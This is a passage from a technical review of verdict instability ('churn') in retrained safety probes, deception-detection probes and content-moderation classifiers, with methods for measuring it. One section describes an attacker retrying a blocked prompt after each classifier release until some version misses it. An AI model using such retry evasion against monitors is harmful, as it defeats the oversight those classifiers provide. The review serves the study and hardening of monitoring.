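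The weight vectors from different seeds had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, so they pointed within 3.6 degrees of each other. The variation in AUROC that Revankar and colleagues report, at most 0.006, is a standard deviation. The largest difference between two seeds was 0.013, on Mistral-7B, where AUROC ranged from 0.9675 to 0.9805. On Qwen-7B it ranged from 0.9958 to 0.9980.

Convexity explains much of the contrast with the Gemini probes. A penalised logistic regression has one optimum, while most of the Gemini designs include a small network and so have many. But if the seed changed only the starting weights and training converged, the cosine would be exactly 1 and AUROC would not change. The seed probably changed the training data too, since an appendix mentions a probe trained on "seed-42 data". If so, the experiment is mainly evidence that new samples of the same kind produce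 nearly the same weights when the signal is this strong.

Two heads whose weight vectors are 3.6 degrees apart can still classify some inputs differently. If both vectors have length 1, their difference has length 0.063. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many feature vectors are almost at right angles to the weights. An input at 85 degrees, with features of length 1, scores 0.087 before the constant term. Switching to the second head changes that score by at most 0.063, and the change would be far smaller for most inputs.

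Revankar and colleagues tested 46 harmless requests that involve encoding, such as explaining how Base64 works. On Mistral-7B, the probe flagged 17% to 22% of them depending on the seed, with an average of 18.8%. Those figures fit counts of 8, 8 and 10 false alarms, which would mean that at least two requests received different verdicts from different seeds.

Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison on Gemma-2 9B, a smaller open model from Google, with 100 seeds for each of 12 public text-classification datasets. This time the linear probe varied most. Its best seed had an AUROC 0.014 above that of its median seed, compared with 0.007 for the basic attention probe. It also performed badly, with a median AUROC of 0.814, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944 on the same model.

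Kramár and colleagues think the problem was the training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many weights. The linear probe probably stopped well short of its optimum. Their general settings (a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.003 and 1,000 steps) would preserve even more of the random starting weights than those of Guthrie and colleagues, because decay removes only about 0.03% of a weight that the data does not constrain. A linear head may therefore be the most or least stable design, depending on whether its training converges.

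### Changing the training examples

Seeds cause little variation compared with the choice of training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception by a language model. Each training example combined a simple statement with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Each probe was a logistic regression trained to predict from the model's activations which instruction it had received.

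The researchers varied the pair of instructions, the set of statements, the layer of the model, and the tokens whose activations the probe averaged. They then calculated how much of the variance in the probes' AUROC came from each factor.

| Source of variance | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
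| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The instructions probably matter most because the statements are the same in both classes, so only the instructions distinguish positive examples from negative ones. Rewriting them changes the definition of deception that the probe learns, much as a new labelling policy does.

The effect can be large enough to reverse how the probe ranks honest and deceptive answers. On one set of test cases, in which the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 with the standard instructions and 0.697 with instructions about lying under pressure. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

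Natarajan and colleagues did not include the random seed as a factor. On Gemma, the four factors left 23.6% of the variance unexplained, which also includes interactions between them. Chance in training can therefore account for at most that much, and probably accounts for much less, because the probes are logistic regressions with an L2 penalty. Each factor's share of the variance also depends on how widely the team varied it. They had a language model write 57 pairs of instructions but tried only three layers on Gemma, and a wider range of layers might have raised the layer's share.

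Choosing instructions raises the same problem as choosing seeds. The instruction pair that did best on held-out validation examples raised average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best pair separately for each test dataset, after seeing the results, raised it to 0.797. Some of the extra gain is probably luck. However, the best instructions were often obviously related to the type of deception in the dataset, and targeted probes also tended to do better on synthetic data where the type was known in advance.

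The sample matters most when there are very few positive examples, such as when a developer has caught a model misbehaving only a handful of times. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonest answers. Most of their experiments used ten seeds, each with a different split of the data into training and test sets.

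Adding many negative examples improved the probes. When the training data included 1,750 ordinary emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails, the AUROC of the five best probes rose by 0.045 on average, and they caught 9.3 percentage points more spam at a false positive rate of 1%. On the honesty task, with 340 negatives, the corresponding gains were 0.055 and 3.4 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains nearly disappeared.

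A simple probe that points from the average negative example to the average positive one shows why negatives help and where their help ends. If both classes are equally spread out, sampling error in its direction has a variance proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.40. With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.20, the same as with ten of each. More negatives can't lower it further, because the five positives alone contribute 0.20.

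Each new positive then has a large effect. By the earlier formula for routine updates, going from five positives to six changes the scores with a standard deviation of about 0.4 times the old probe's sampling error. A team in this position can expect borderline verdicts to change every time it finds another real case.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives with this synthetic spam raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the positives ten or twenty times made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real examples, and they suspect the probes overfitted to the style of the generated text. They report gains averaged over seeds, which don't show how much two probes would disagree if they learned from different sets of five positives.

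### Published spread without flips

Anthropic's early work on cheap monitors reports variation between runs, but only in overall performance. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons by reusing the computations of a Claude model. They trained linear probes on its activations. They also made copies of its last layers and retrained those as a classifier. (A layer here is a full layer of the language model, far larger than a classification head.)

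The researchers trained the layer-based classifiers with two or three different data orders and plotted the runs both separately and as an average. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement, and they describe any possible gain as "within inter-run noise". So shuffling the roughly 70,000 training prompts differently affected the results at least as much as retraining fifteen extra layers. The linear probes were logistic regressions with an L2 penalty, so data order should not affect them if training converged.

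Cunningham and colleagues' main measure averages the detection rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They chose it partly because detection at a single false positive rate was too noisy. The average is sensible for comparing methods, but a deployed detector has to work at a particular threshold, where the noise that the average removes would still affect users.

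Their regularisation settings are also relevant to the unstable EMA probe for Gemini. They used a penalty 100 times as strong for probes that train on averaged activations as for probes that read only the last token. The EMA probe needed the stronger penalty because it applies its weights to single tokens, whose activations vary much more than averages do.

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts on nine language models, with three seeds each. The standard deviation of AUROC was between 0.003 and 0.009 for the best single-layer probe, depending on the model, and between 0.001 and 0.006 for their own method, which combines scores from all layers. On a harder subset of real conversations and human-labelled data, the pooled standard deviations were 0.021 and 0.015, respectively, though these may include differences between the models.

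Sim and Park split the prompts 70/30 into training and test data. If the seed also changed the split, as seems likely, some of the spread between seeds comes from testing on different prompts. Their method averaged an AUROC of 0.955 and the closest competing method 0.954, a difference well within that spread on most of the models.

None of these studies reports how many inputs changed verdict after retraining. Such counts seem to be very rare for safety probes, even though a team that has saved its features and trained several heads only needs to compare the verdicts from two of them.

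The Gemini losses put some limits on churn, because the churn between two versions lies between the difference and the sum of their error rates. This also holds for averages over datasets if they use the same weights as the loss, which gives the following ranges for the median and best seeds.

| Probe design | Lowest possible churn | Highest possible churn |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention, 20 sets, highest token | 5.4% | 9.8% |
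| Rolling attention, 10 sets, highest window | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Linear, mean | 0.3% | 12.5% |

At least 5% of verdicts, by weight, must have changed between the two seeds of the 20-set probe. For the mean linear probe, the limits on churn are too wide to be informative. Its loss was nearly the same for both seeds, but it made so many errors that the two seeds could have made very different ones. The theory suggests that its churn was near the lower limit if training came close to the optimum, but the results on Gemma make it doubtful that training did.

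Changing a probe's design can flip many verdicts even if the loss barely changes. The chosen rolling attention probe had a test loss of 2.50%, and the final AlphaEvolve probe had 2.53%. The rolling attention probe missed 22.0% of attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, while the AlphaEvolve probe missed 32.1%. Replacing one with the other would therefore change the verdict on at least 10% of those attacks.

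### The same probe with different arithmetic

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, compared verdicts one by one, but the probes stayed the same while their features changed slightly. The features changed because of rounding in the language model, which depends on how many texts a GPU processes at once (the batch size) and how many digits the number format keeps. A service can change both without retraining anything.

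The study covered three language models, three batch sizes and three number formats. Khatri trained 768 probes, some linear and some with one or three hidden layers, to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages. The counts of individual verdicts come from a subset of probes that read the model's final layer and were trained on features in the most precise format. Each count is for a pair of runs that differ in batch size or number format. The column for diverged text covers cases where the model generated different tokens in the two runs.

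| Token that the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all cases | Same generated text | Diverged text | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

About one in 1,300 verdicts (0.076%) changed at the prompt, where both runs had read the same text. Rounding rarely moves a score far enough to cross the threshold. None of 201,960 verdicts changed when the most precise format (32 bits) was used and only the batch size varied.

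The larger figures come from changes in the text. A language model often gives two possible next tokens almost equal scores, and a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, so the probe reads different text. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds coarsely, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases but only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts at the prompt. By the 20th token, a quarter of the pairs of runs had different tokens.

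Most of these flips did not show up in accuracy. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed but accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points, because 6,671 flips in one direction nearly cancelled 6,813 in the other. AUROC changed by no more than 0.05 percentage points.

Khatri trained each probe only once and lists the lack of a comparison between seeds as a limitation, so the percentages can't show whether retraining would cause more flips than rounding does. In a separate check, rerunning the whole training procedure with the same seed on the same saved activations reproduced every accuracy exactly. This suggests that rounding during training doesn't necessarily disturb small heads, although it did disturb the deep image networks studied by Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

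The results give a baseline for comparing retrained heads, because rounding alone can flip some decisions. A team that recomputes the features for each version may mistake these flips for effects of retraining, and a monitor that reads generated text could show many more of them when the text diverges. The baseline may also be higher for safety monitors than for film reviews and spam. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive because they run at low false positive rates on harder inputs, where more of the important cases lie close to the threshold.

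## Moderation classifiers and deployed services

Khatri's probes stayed the same while their features changed. The most complete count of individual verdicts from retrained safety classifiers comes from content moderation, where Gomez and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers 60 times.

### Sixty toxicity classifiers

The researchers tested eight widely downloaded toxicity classifiers and trained new versions of the best two, changing only the seed. The first has 355 million weights and was trained on 4,601 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written remarks about minority groups, many of them hostile without any slur. The second has 124 million weights and was trained on 100,000 online comments released by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The researchers trained the first with 40 seeds and the second with 20, then discarded the runs whose training error was clearly worse than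 that of the published model. This left 35 runs of the first and 16 of the second.

They tested both families on ToxiGen, DynaHate, Social Bias Frames, and HateXplain. The DynaHate texts were written to fool a classifier, and Social Bias Frames contains mostly implicit insults. The table gives the share of texts on which an average pair of models disagreed and the share on which at least one pair in the family disagreed.

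| Test set | ToxiGen family, average pair | ToxiGen family, any two of 35 | Jigsaw family, average pair | Jigsaw family, any two of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.8% | 28.6% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 8.4% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 8.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| HateXplain | 8.4% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 34.2% | 6.9% | 23.9% |

The paper's main figure, that about 30% of texts could receive a different decision under another seed, summarises the "any two" columns, which measure ambiguity and so grow with the number of models. A platform that replaced one ToxiGen model with another would have had churn of about 8.3% on these texts. On a typical disputed text, about five of the 35 models disagreed with the other 30. The number of models also explains part of the gap between 34.2% and 23.9%, since the average disagreement between pairs of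 models differs much less between the two families.

Gomez and colleagues overstate the randomness when they compare the classifiers to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases. If the models decided every disputed text by a fair coin flip, two models would disagree on half of those texts, or 17% of all texts, which is twice the measured rate.

The test sets are also deliberately hard. The published ToxiGen model correctly classifies 83.4% of the ToxiGen test set but only 58.1% of DynaHate, where a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 56% of the time. Two retrained models disagree on 8.4% of DynaHate, while the published model misclassifies 42% of it, so most of the errors there probably recur in every run.

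Everyday traffic should produce fewer flips, though how many fewer is hard to say. On WikiDetox, a collection of comments by Wikipedia editors, two models from the Jigsaw family disagreed on only 1.3% of texts. This figure is too low because the models had trained on those comments. The ToxiGen models, which had not, disagreed on 6.3%.

None of these figures isolates the head's effect, because every run changed the whole language model. To measure that effect, the researchers would have had to freeze one trained model below its head and train new heads on its features. The theory doesn't determine the effect either, since it is consistent with anything from no flips to many, depending on the head's design and training.

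### Targeted groups and unanimous labels

Ambiguity varied with the group that a text targeted, which may not be the group that wrote it. In the ToxiGen family, ambiguity was about 35% for anti-LGBTQ texts and about 30% for misogynist or misandrist ones. The Jigsaw family had larger gaps, with more than twice as much ambiguity for racist texts as for misogynist or misandrist ones.

The cause of the gaps is unknown. According to the churn formula, a group's texts flip more often if more of them score near the threshold or if their scores vary more between runs, and the study does not separate these two effects. The study also pools four datasets of different difficulty, so a group that appears mostly in the harder ones would look less stable for that reason alone.

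Group differences can depend on the seed. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, data order is an important influence on how evenly a model treats groups. The summary also cites earlier work on toxic text in which results varied too much between seeds to reveal any trend in bias with model size. Gomez and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because they measured ambiguity across many seeds.

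They also asked whether the models were just reproducing disagreement among people. For WikiDetox and a second collection, Measuring Hate Speech, they had each annotator's labels. They called a text clear if all its annotators agreed and unclear otherwise. The models disagreed with each other more on unclear texts, although none had seen how the annotators divided. But the models also disagreed often on clear texts, so agreement among annotators does not guarantee that models will agree.

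The "clear" texts in Measuring Hate Speech may not all be clear, because some texts had only one annotator and count as unanimous automatically unless the researchers removed them. WikiDetox is a stricter test because every comment had at least eight annotators, but this applies only to the ToxiGen family, since the Jigsaw models had trained on WikiDetox.

### Work since 2024

No one seems to have repeated this experiment directly. Several newer studies train moderation classifiers with more than one seed, but they report only aggregate scores. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) uses two of the same test collections. It trains a BERT classifier on implicit hate speech with four seeds. The standard deviation of its macro F1 was 0.0025 on test data of the same kind, 0.0119 on Social Bias Frames and 0.0036 on DynaHate. The paper calls the results stable,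 and they are by that measure, but two of its models could still disagree on 8% of texts, as those of Gomez and colleagues did, if flips in opposite directions nearly cancel. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) also reports low deviations in F1 over three seeds for a model that screens prompts.

*To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of hate-speech classifiers, counts the predictions that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong, but across different models and definitions of hate speech, not different seeds. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, also compare separate systems, and attribute the disagreements to systematic differences in where each system's decision boundary lies. A platform that switches providers should also expect such flips, but they are not evidence about retraining.

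### Perspective's changing scores

Customers of a commercial moderation service send in a text and get back a score. They cannot train the classifier 40 times, and they can detect a new version only by sending in the same text again later.

In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw that scores a text's toxicity between 0 and 1. The dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation, and its creators had scored both parts with Perspective before September 2020. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that the average toxicity score fell from 0.29 to 0.19 (34%) for prompts and from 0.38 to 0.28 for continuations.

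With a cutoff of 0.5, the number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so churn was a little over 10%.

Part of the fall may come from how the creators built the collection. They picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, although high-scoring sentences presumably make up much less than a quarter of those on the web. Some sentences will have reached the top quarter only because the 2020 version scored them too high, and a different version would tend to score those lower even if it were no better overall. The selection also put more sentences near the cutoff than ordinary traffic would have, which raises churn.

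Scores also fell for texts that nobody had chosen by their old scores, so selection does not fully explain the drop. One example is UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, published only months before. Its main measure takes the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt and averages those scores over all prompts. This average fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same generated texts, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such a large change.

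The new scores also changed the toxicity rankings on HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models. HELM stored the toxicity result each model received when it joined. Rescoring in April 2023 changed 13 of those results and the ranks of 24 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd without any change to the model or its answers.

### Present status of the two services

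Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no help with moving to another service. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without announcing it and giving users no way to keep requesting an older version. They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Those scores will remain available for comparison with other classifiers, but after that date nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score new texts with any version of Perspective.

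As of November 2026, OpenAI's moderation service is still running and free. For each category of harm, it returns a score and a yes-or-no verdict, plus an overall flag. In its guide, OpenAI announces continuous upgrades to the underlying model and warns that custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Customers who set their own thresholds can adjust them after an upgrade, but those who rely on the built-in flag have no threshold to adjust, even though those verdicts can flip too. OpenAI also advises against using the scores to block content automatically.

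This warning is compatible with OpenAI's earlier promise, in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), that its scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models" because they now represented probabilities. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 break the rules. Calibration keeps the meaning of a score the same across versions, but two calibrated versions can still give the same text different scores, such as 0.7 and 0.4.

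Customers access the current model through a single name, omni-moderation-latest, and Hartmann and colleagues object that the model behind that name may change. A customer can tell how an upgrade changed the scores on its own traffic only if it saved the old scores beforehand.

### What a list of scores cannot separate

If a service scored a post at 0.62 last year and scores it at 0.48 today, the provider may have retrained the head on the same features, replaced the underlying language model, added new training examples, relabelled old ones under a revised policy, or changed how raw scores are converted to published ones. Any of these changes could produce the same two scores. Some of them also act through others, because new labels affect the score only by changing the head or the features.

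Saving more scores isn't enough to show whether only the final layer changed. If the archived texts have linearly independent feature vectors, some linear head on the old features can reproduce any list of new raw scores exactly, whatever the real cause was. An exact fit is no longer guaranteed when there are many more texts than features, and a poor fit would then rule out a new linear head as the only cause. But only the provider has the features needed for this test.

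If a provider converts its scores to a new scale and keeps their order, every text that crosses a fixed cutoff crosses it in the same direction. The 232 prompts that crossed in the opposite direction from the other 10,000 therefore show that Perspective's ranking of texts had changed. The 10,000 fit a general downward shift much better than independent noise. Neither pattern shows that the head was the source of the change.

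Company announcements sometimes supply the missing details, but they tend to describe many changes at once. In September 2024 OpenAI moved its classifier to a new base model, GPT-4o, added two categories of harm and recalibrated the scores in one release. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of a new head from the verdicts that flipped in that upgrade. Records from deployed services show that verdicts change between versions, and by how much, but they can't be used to test the theory about heads on fixed features.

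### Whether flips do harm

Suppose a new head wrongly blocks as many harmless posts as the old one, but not the same ones. On one view, the change makes nothing worse, because the same number of people are treated wrongly and there was never a reason to spare one set of people rather than the other. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) asks whether such arbitrariness is harmful at all if only very uncertain predictions flip, or if every group is equally exposed to it.

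*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a model from a set of equally good ones cannot be arbitrary. It follows the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman in defining a model as arbitrary if it does not serve the purposes of the person using it, and every model in such a set does serve those purposes.

Gomez and colleagues reject the arithmetic behind the first view. They argue that removing someone's post for no good reason harms that person, and that the harm is no smaller because the same model corrected an error against somebody else. They base this on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires restrictions on speech to follow from law and be necessary. No one could offer a user a random seed as the reason for a removal. The size of the effect is secondary for them, so pointing out that 8.3% is a fairer figure than 34% would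 do little to answer their objection. They concede that the covenant binds states and reaches companies only indirectly, through national laws and voluntary principles.

Defenders of the first view can reply that every threshold treats similar cases differently. Even if the head never changes, a threshold of 0.5 blocks a post that scores 0.51 but not one that scores 0.49, and human moderators disagree with one another too. This is a good reply for texts on which reasonable people differ, but a weaker one for texts that all annotators labelled alike. For those texts, one of the two verdicts is plainly a mistake, and the seed determines which users it affects.

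If a platform handles an appeal by running the post through its current classifier, the result may depend on whether the classifier has been updated since the original decision. Users also cannot tell whether their own case was decided arbitrarily, because finding out requires comparing several trained models. Human review costs more but addresses both problems, provided the classifier's score does not sway the reviewer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on equally accurate models generally does not test whether differences in their scores change human decisions.

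Retraining can also make audits misleading. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) examined commercial moderation services and found that words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed heavily to false alarms. If a provider retrains its classifier and an auditor rechecks only the posts it had misclassified, many will be classified correctly just because the errors near the threshold have moved to other posts. The auditor needs new examples to find out whether the weakness is gone.

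Equal error rates are also harder to achieve than they seem, because they would have to hold within each group and each type of content, not just overall. Even then, an attacker whose prompt is blocked can retry it after every release and needs only one version to miss it. If each version has an independent 5% chance of missing the prompt, the chance that at least one of ten versions misses it is about 40%, as with the ten runs in the earlier example. Ambiguity is therefore the relevant measure against an attacker who keeps trying, since a constant error rate offers less protection than it appears to.

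Creel and Hellman are best known for an argument about scale. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of arbitrary decisions by language models, restates the point that arbitrariness carries a distinct moral weight when one system is applied widely. A writer whom one moderator treats unfairly can usually publish elsewhere. If the New York Times, Vox Media and many smaller sites all use the same classifier, as they did with Perspective, one unlucky training run can get the same comment blocked on all of them. On this argument, the disagreements that Fasching and Lelkes found between providers have an advantage, because a text that one system blocks may get through another. The counterargument is that if someone notices a mistake in a shared classifier, its provider can correct it everywhere at once.

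A platform could avoid flips by never retraining its classifier, but that would not answer the objection about scale. The seed of the single training run would still have determined the outcome of the disputed cases, and the same people would stay blocked for as long as the classifier remained in use.

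## How to measure variation between retraining runs

Training and comparing many heads takes little compute once the features are saved. Choosing the inputs and keeping other sources of noise out of the result is harder.

### The evaluation set

The team should evaluate every run on the same set of inputs and should not use that set to train any head or choose any threshold. The set starts with a random sample of ordinary traffic. Most of those inputs score too far from the threshold for retraining to change their decisions, so the team adds inputs near the threshold and weights all the inputs to correct for the oversampling.

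Take the earlier detector with churn of about 1.1% and 2% of traffic in each one-logit interval near the threshold. The band within 2 logits of the threshold, as scored by the incumbent (the head now deployed), therefore contains 8% of traffic and nearly all the flips. From a million inputs, the team draws 5,000 of the 80,000 inside the band and 5,000 of the 920,000 outside it. Each input from inside then stands for 16 inputs and each one from outside for 184. With these numbers as weights $w_i$, the estimate of churn is

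$$\hat C=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\left[h_A(x_i)\neq h_B(x_i)\right]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

About 700 of the 10,000 sampled inputs flip, so the unweighted estimate of churn would be 7%. The weighted estimate is right on average, and its standard error from the choice of inputs is about 3.5% of its value, compared with 9.4% for an estimate from 10,000 inputs drawn at random.

The sample from outside the band shouldn't be too small, because an unusual input can score far from the threshold and still flip. A band based on one kind of head may also work poorly for another. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that scores from neural networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty poorly predicted which inputs flipped in standard networks.

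If one input in a thousand is an attack, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten, which is too few to measure churn on attacks reliably, so the team also needs an archive of known attacks. The team should report churn on the archive separately, because adding these attacks to the random sample would overrepresent attacks in the traffic-wide figure. The archive contains only attacks that somebody noticed, and churn on unnoticed attacks may be different.

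### The noise floor of the serving system

Before comparing two heads, the team should run one head twice through the serving system at its real batch sizes. Any flips then come from rounding in the features. Khatri found few such flips when the text stayed the same and many when generated text diverged. He suggests, among other remedies, recomputing the features from the finished text with deterministic settings before passing them to the probe.

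If the team runs all the heads on the same saved features, rounding does not affect the comparison. If it recomputes the features for each version, the variances from rounding and retraining add up. Churn is proportional to the standard deviation, so if rounding alone causes 0.3% churn and the total is 0.5%, retraining alone accounts for 0.4%, not the 0.2% that subtraction would give, because 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². This assumes that rounding moves all scores near the threshold by similar amounts, which is false for diverged text.

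### Varying one factor at a time

The team then trains several sets of heads. The heads in the first set differ only in seed, those in the second only in training sample, and those in the third only in labels, for example because different annotators judged the same texts. To measure the effect of the threshold data, the team keeps one head fixed and redraws the harmless examples used to set its threshold. In a final set, all of these vary at once, as they would in a real release.

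Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the effect of the seed from the effect of the training data. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks 100 times each on simulated data and on records of heart attack patients, always scoring the same 10,000 test cases. In the larger networks, changing only the seed moved individual predictions about as much as drawing a new training sample. Logistic regression was more stable. Accuracy did not reveal this difference. On the simulated data, with 500 training examples, every model type had an average accuracy between 72.4% and 73.8%.

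The new training samples should resemble the update the team is planning. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared a network trained on all the data with one trained on half of it to imitate a large update, and with one trained on 95% of it to imitate a small update. For standard networks on three datasets about income and lending, churn was 4.2% to 5.8% for the large update and 0.7% to 2.9% for the small one. By the earlier formula for routine updates, a fully trained linear head should have about 4.4 times less churn for the small update than for the large one. On two of the three datasets, the networks' churn fell by only about half, probably because they also had seed noise, which doesn't shrink with the size of the update.

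Seed experiments can't replace data experiments either. Reruns of the old network disagreed on 73% to 85% of the inputs that flipped in the small update, but on only 47% to 68% of those that flipped in the large one.

Holding the other factors at a single setting can mislead, since the effect of the seed may depend on the data sample. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, repeat each one-factor experiment under many settings of the other factors and average the standard deviations. After also accounting for the choice of examples, they found that language models were not consistently sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, contrary to what earlier researchers had believed. Ten values of the factor under study and 20 settings of the rest were enough for stable results. That makes 200 runs per factor, which is practical for small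 heads on saved features but often not when training the whole network.

### A crossed design

Training a head for every combination of, say, ten seeds and ten data samples measures both factors with 100 runs. Dodge and colleagues used such a design for initial weights and data order, but they analysed overall performance. For flips, the quantity to analyse is the score of a single input. Under seed $a$ and sample $d$ it is

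$$s_{ad}=\mu+\alpha_a+\delta_d+\gamma_{ad}$$

where $\alpha_a$ is the average effect of the seed, $\delta_d$ the average effect of the sample, and $\gamma_{ad}$ the part that depends on the combination. With $A$ seeds and $D$ samples, let $M_\alpha$ be $D$ times the variance of the seed averages and $M_\delta$ be $A$ times the variance of the sample averages. Let $M_\gamma$ be the sum of the squared remainders divided by $(A-1)(D-1)$. The variance components are then

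$$\hat\sigma_\gamma^2=M_\gamma\qquad\hat\sigma_\alpha^2=\frac{M_\alpha-M_\gamma}{D}\qquad\hat\sigma_\delta^2=\frac{M_\delta-M_\gamma}{A}$$

The subtraction is necessary because a seed's average over ten samples still contains a tenth of the combination variance.

If $M_\alpha$ is 0.13, $M_\delta$ is 1.03 and $M_\gamma$ is 0.03, the seed accounts for a variance of 0.01, the sample for 0.10 and their interaction for 0.03. Using the same seed in every release would remove only the 0.01, because the interaction would still vary with each new sample. Churn would fall by about 4%. Averaging the variance components over inputs near the threshold gives figures that are relevant to flips.

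To separate the sources of variation between retraining runs, it is better to analyze scores than verdicts. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) used a crossed design to study agents that learn to fetch a ball in a small grid world. After training 30 agents with memory, Reveron-Fonseca replayed each one three more times on the same maps, with the same weights but new random draws for its actions. This evaluation noise explained 16% of the variance between seeds in success rates, but 76% of the variance in yes-or-no verdicts on whether an agent had learned the task. Replaying changed the verdict on 8 of the 30 agents. A classification head has far less evaluation noise, but converting its scores to verdicts at a threshold still discards information.

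*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a closer parallel to a retrained head, crosses six text encoders with four scoring heads on two writing tasks by each of 300 people. Each combination has only one score, so the highest-order interaction can't be separated from leftover error. The same is true of a head that always gives the same score to the same input. Estimates of small variance components can also be negative by chance, and are usually reported as zero.

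Some factors should not go into such a model as random effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random components, which shrink when researchers average over more draws, from fixed choices such as the model or the scoring method. Seeds, data samples, and annotators working under one policy are random draws. A revised labelling policy is a fixed choice, so the team should report separately how many verdicts it changes.

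### Four runs by hand

This invented example has five inputs and four runs, with everything varying between runs. Each entry is the input's score minus that run's threshold, in logits, so the detector flags an input when the entry is positive.

| Input | Label | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Standard deviation | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.24 | 0 of 6 |
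| B | Harmless | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 3 of 6 |
| C | Harmless | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 4 of 6 |
| D | Harmful | −3.0 | −0.4 | −2.2 | −2.4 | 1.12 | 0 of 6 |
| E | Harmless | −4.1 | −3.9 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0.08 | 0 of 6 |

Four runs make six pairs, and checking each pair on five inputs gives 30 comparisons. The runs disagree in seven of these, so average churn is 7/30, or 23.3%. Churn for individual pairs ranges from 0% (runs 1 and 3) to 40% (run 2 with run 1 or run 3).

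Some agreement would occur even between unrelated detectors. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Runs 1 and 2 agree on 60% of the inputs. Each run flags two of the five inputs, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%, and κ is 0.08/0.48, or 0.17. The average κ over all six pairs is 0.53.

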